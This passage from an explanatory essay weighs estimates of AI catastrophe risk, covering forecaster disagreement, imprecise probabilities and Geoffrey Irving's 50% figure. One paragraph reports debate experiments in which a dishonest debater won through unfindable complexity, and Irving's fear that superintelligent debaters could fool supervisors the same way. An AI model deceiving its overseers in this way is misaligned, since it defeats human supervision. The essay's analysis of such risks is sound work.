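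The two groups may also have multiplied probabilities to estimate opposite outcomes. According to a reader of the full report, the concerned group began its summary of its own view by saying that many things have to go right for people to survive. If an outcome needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones happen, the outcome has a 33% chance. A forecaster can therefore get a 33% chance of survival or a 33% chance of catastrophe, depending on which outcome they assume needs all five.

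When a long argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, that is some evidence that the argument is not good enough. Another reader considered it strong evidence, but superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament. An estimate as low as 0.12% also leaves very little room for error. A sceptic who thinks the risk would be 5% if their reasoning were mistaken can hold that estimate only if they put the chance of being mistaken at 2.4% at most.

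The study was small, and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped recruit the concerned group, so the two medians do not represent experts and forecasters in general.

### Whether a single probability is justified

Some philosophers and risk analysts think that evidence this thin does not justify any precise number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the difficulty with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You could put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, the share among the sides you have seen. But you know only that one of the six sides has a star and two do not. Lohn calls 1/6, the share of sides known to have a star, your belief in a star, and 4/6, the share that could have one, its plausibility. The gap between them comes from your ignorance of the three unseen sides.

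A single probability doesn't show how large that gap is. Lohn shows that the concerned group's initial 25% could come from someone with strong evidence on both sides, who is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety. It could also come from someone with almost no evidence, who is 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety and ignorant about the rest. He recommends asking forecasters to rate the strength of the evidence for and against catastrophe separately.

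A related approach represents a person's uncertainty by a range of probabilities, and the person prefers one action to another only if it is better at every point in the range. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 100 units. The measure is worthwhile if the risk without it is above 2%. Someone whose range is 5% to 40% should adopt it, and narrowing the range would make no difference. If the range is 1% to 40%, the approach doesn't settle the choice, and the person has to decide on other grounds, such as whether the measure would be easy to reverse.

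Critics object that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single number, and that anyone who has to act ends up betting on something anyway. Defenders can reply that a range at least shows which decisions depend on the arbitrary part. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) supports the critics on the need to act. It compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning either, and risk managers routinely have to use rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is also a choice. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, similarly holds that uncertainty about such high stakes is itself a reason for caution and research.

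This reasoning could seem to justify banning almost anything, if someone imagined a bad enough outcome. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of Carlsmith's figure and the concerned group's, but less clearly of the sceptics' 0.12%.

### Irving's 50%

Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at 50%, without claiming precision. He uses the number to summarise a set of unresolved disputes rather than deriving it from a chain of premises.

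Irving describes some of these disputes in his interview with 80,000 Hours. One is whether a model that behaves fairly well will help to train its successors to behave better, or whether training will push them towards bad behaviour wherever they start. When he and Dario Amodei both worked at OpenAI, in about 2018, they already disagreed about how well good behaviour carries over. Another dispute is whether AI systems can supervise one another by debating. In experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI with human debaters, a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. Irving knows of no good solution, and thinks the same problem could well affect superintelligent debaters.

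Irving's figure of 50% reflects a judgement about how the open disputes combine, as well as ignorance about how each will turn out. Suppose there are two independent disputes, each equally likely to go either way. The chance of catastrophe is 75% if survival depends on both turning out well, but 25% if one is enough.

Evidence should also change a 50% estimate of this kind more than it changes the 50% for a fair coin. After ten heads in a row, the chance of another is still 50% if you know the coin is fair, but Laplace's rule puts it at 11/12, or about 92%, if you know nothing about the coin. Someone who shares Irving's view should likewise expect to change their estimate a lot if researchers settle even one of the main disputes.

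People who reject precise probabilities could accept most of this and still refuse to give the number. They think 50% wrongly implies that catastrophe and survival are equally likely, so that one small piece of good news would make survival more likely. A range such as 20% to 80% does not imply this. The two views lead to the same action whenever the whole range is on one side of the threshold for acting. If a pause in AI development were justified at any risk above 10%, Irving and someone with that range would both support it. If it were justified only above 40%, Irving would still support it, but the range alone would not determine whether to pause.
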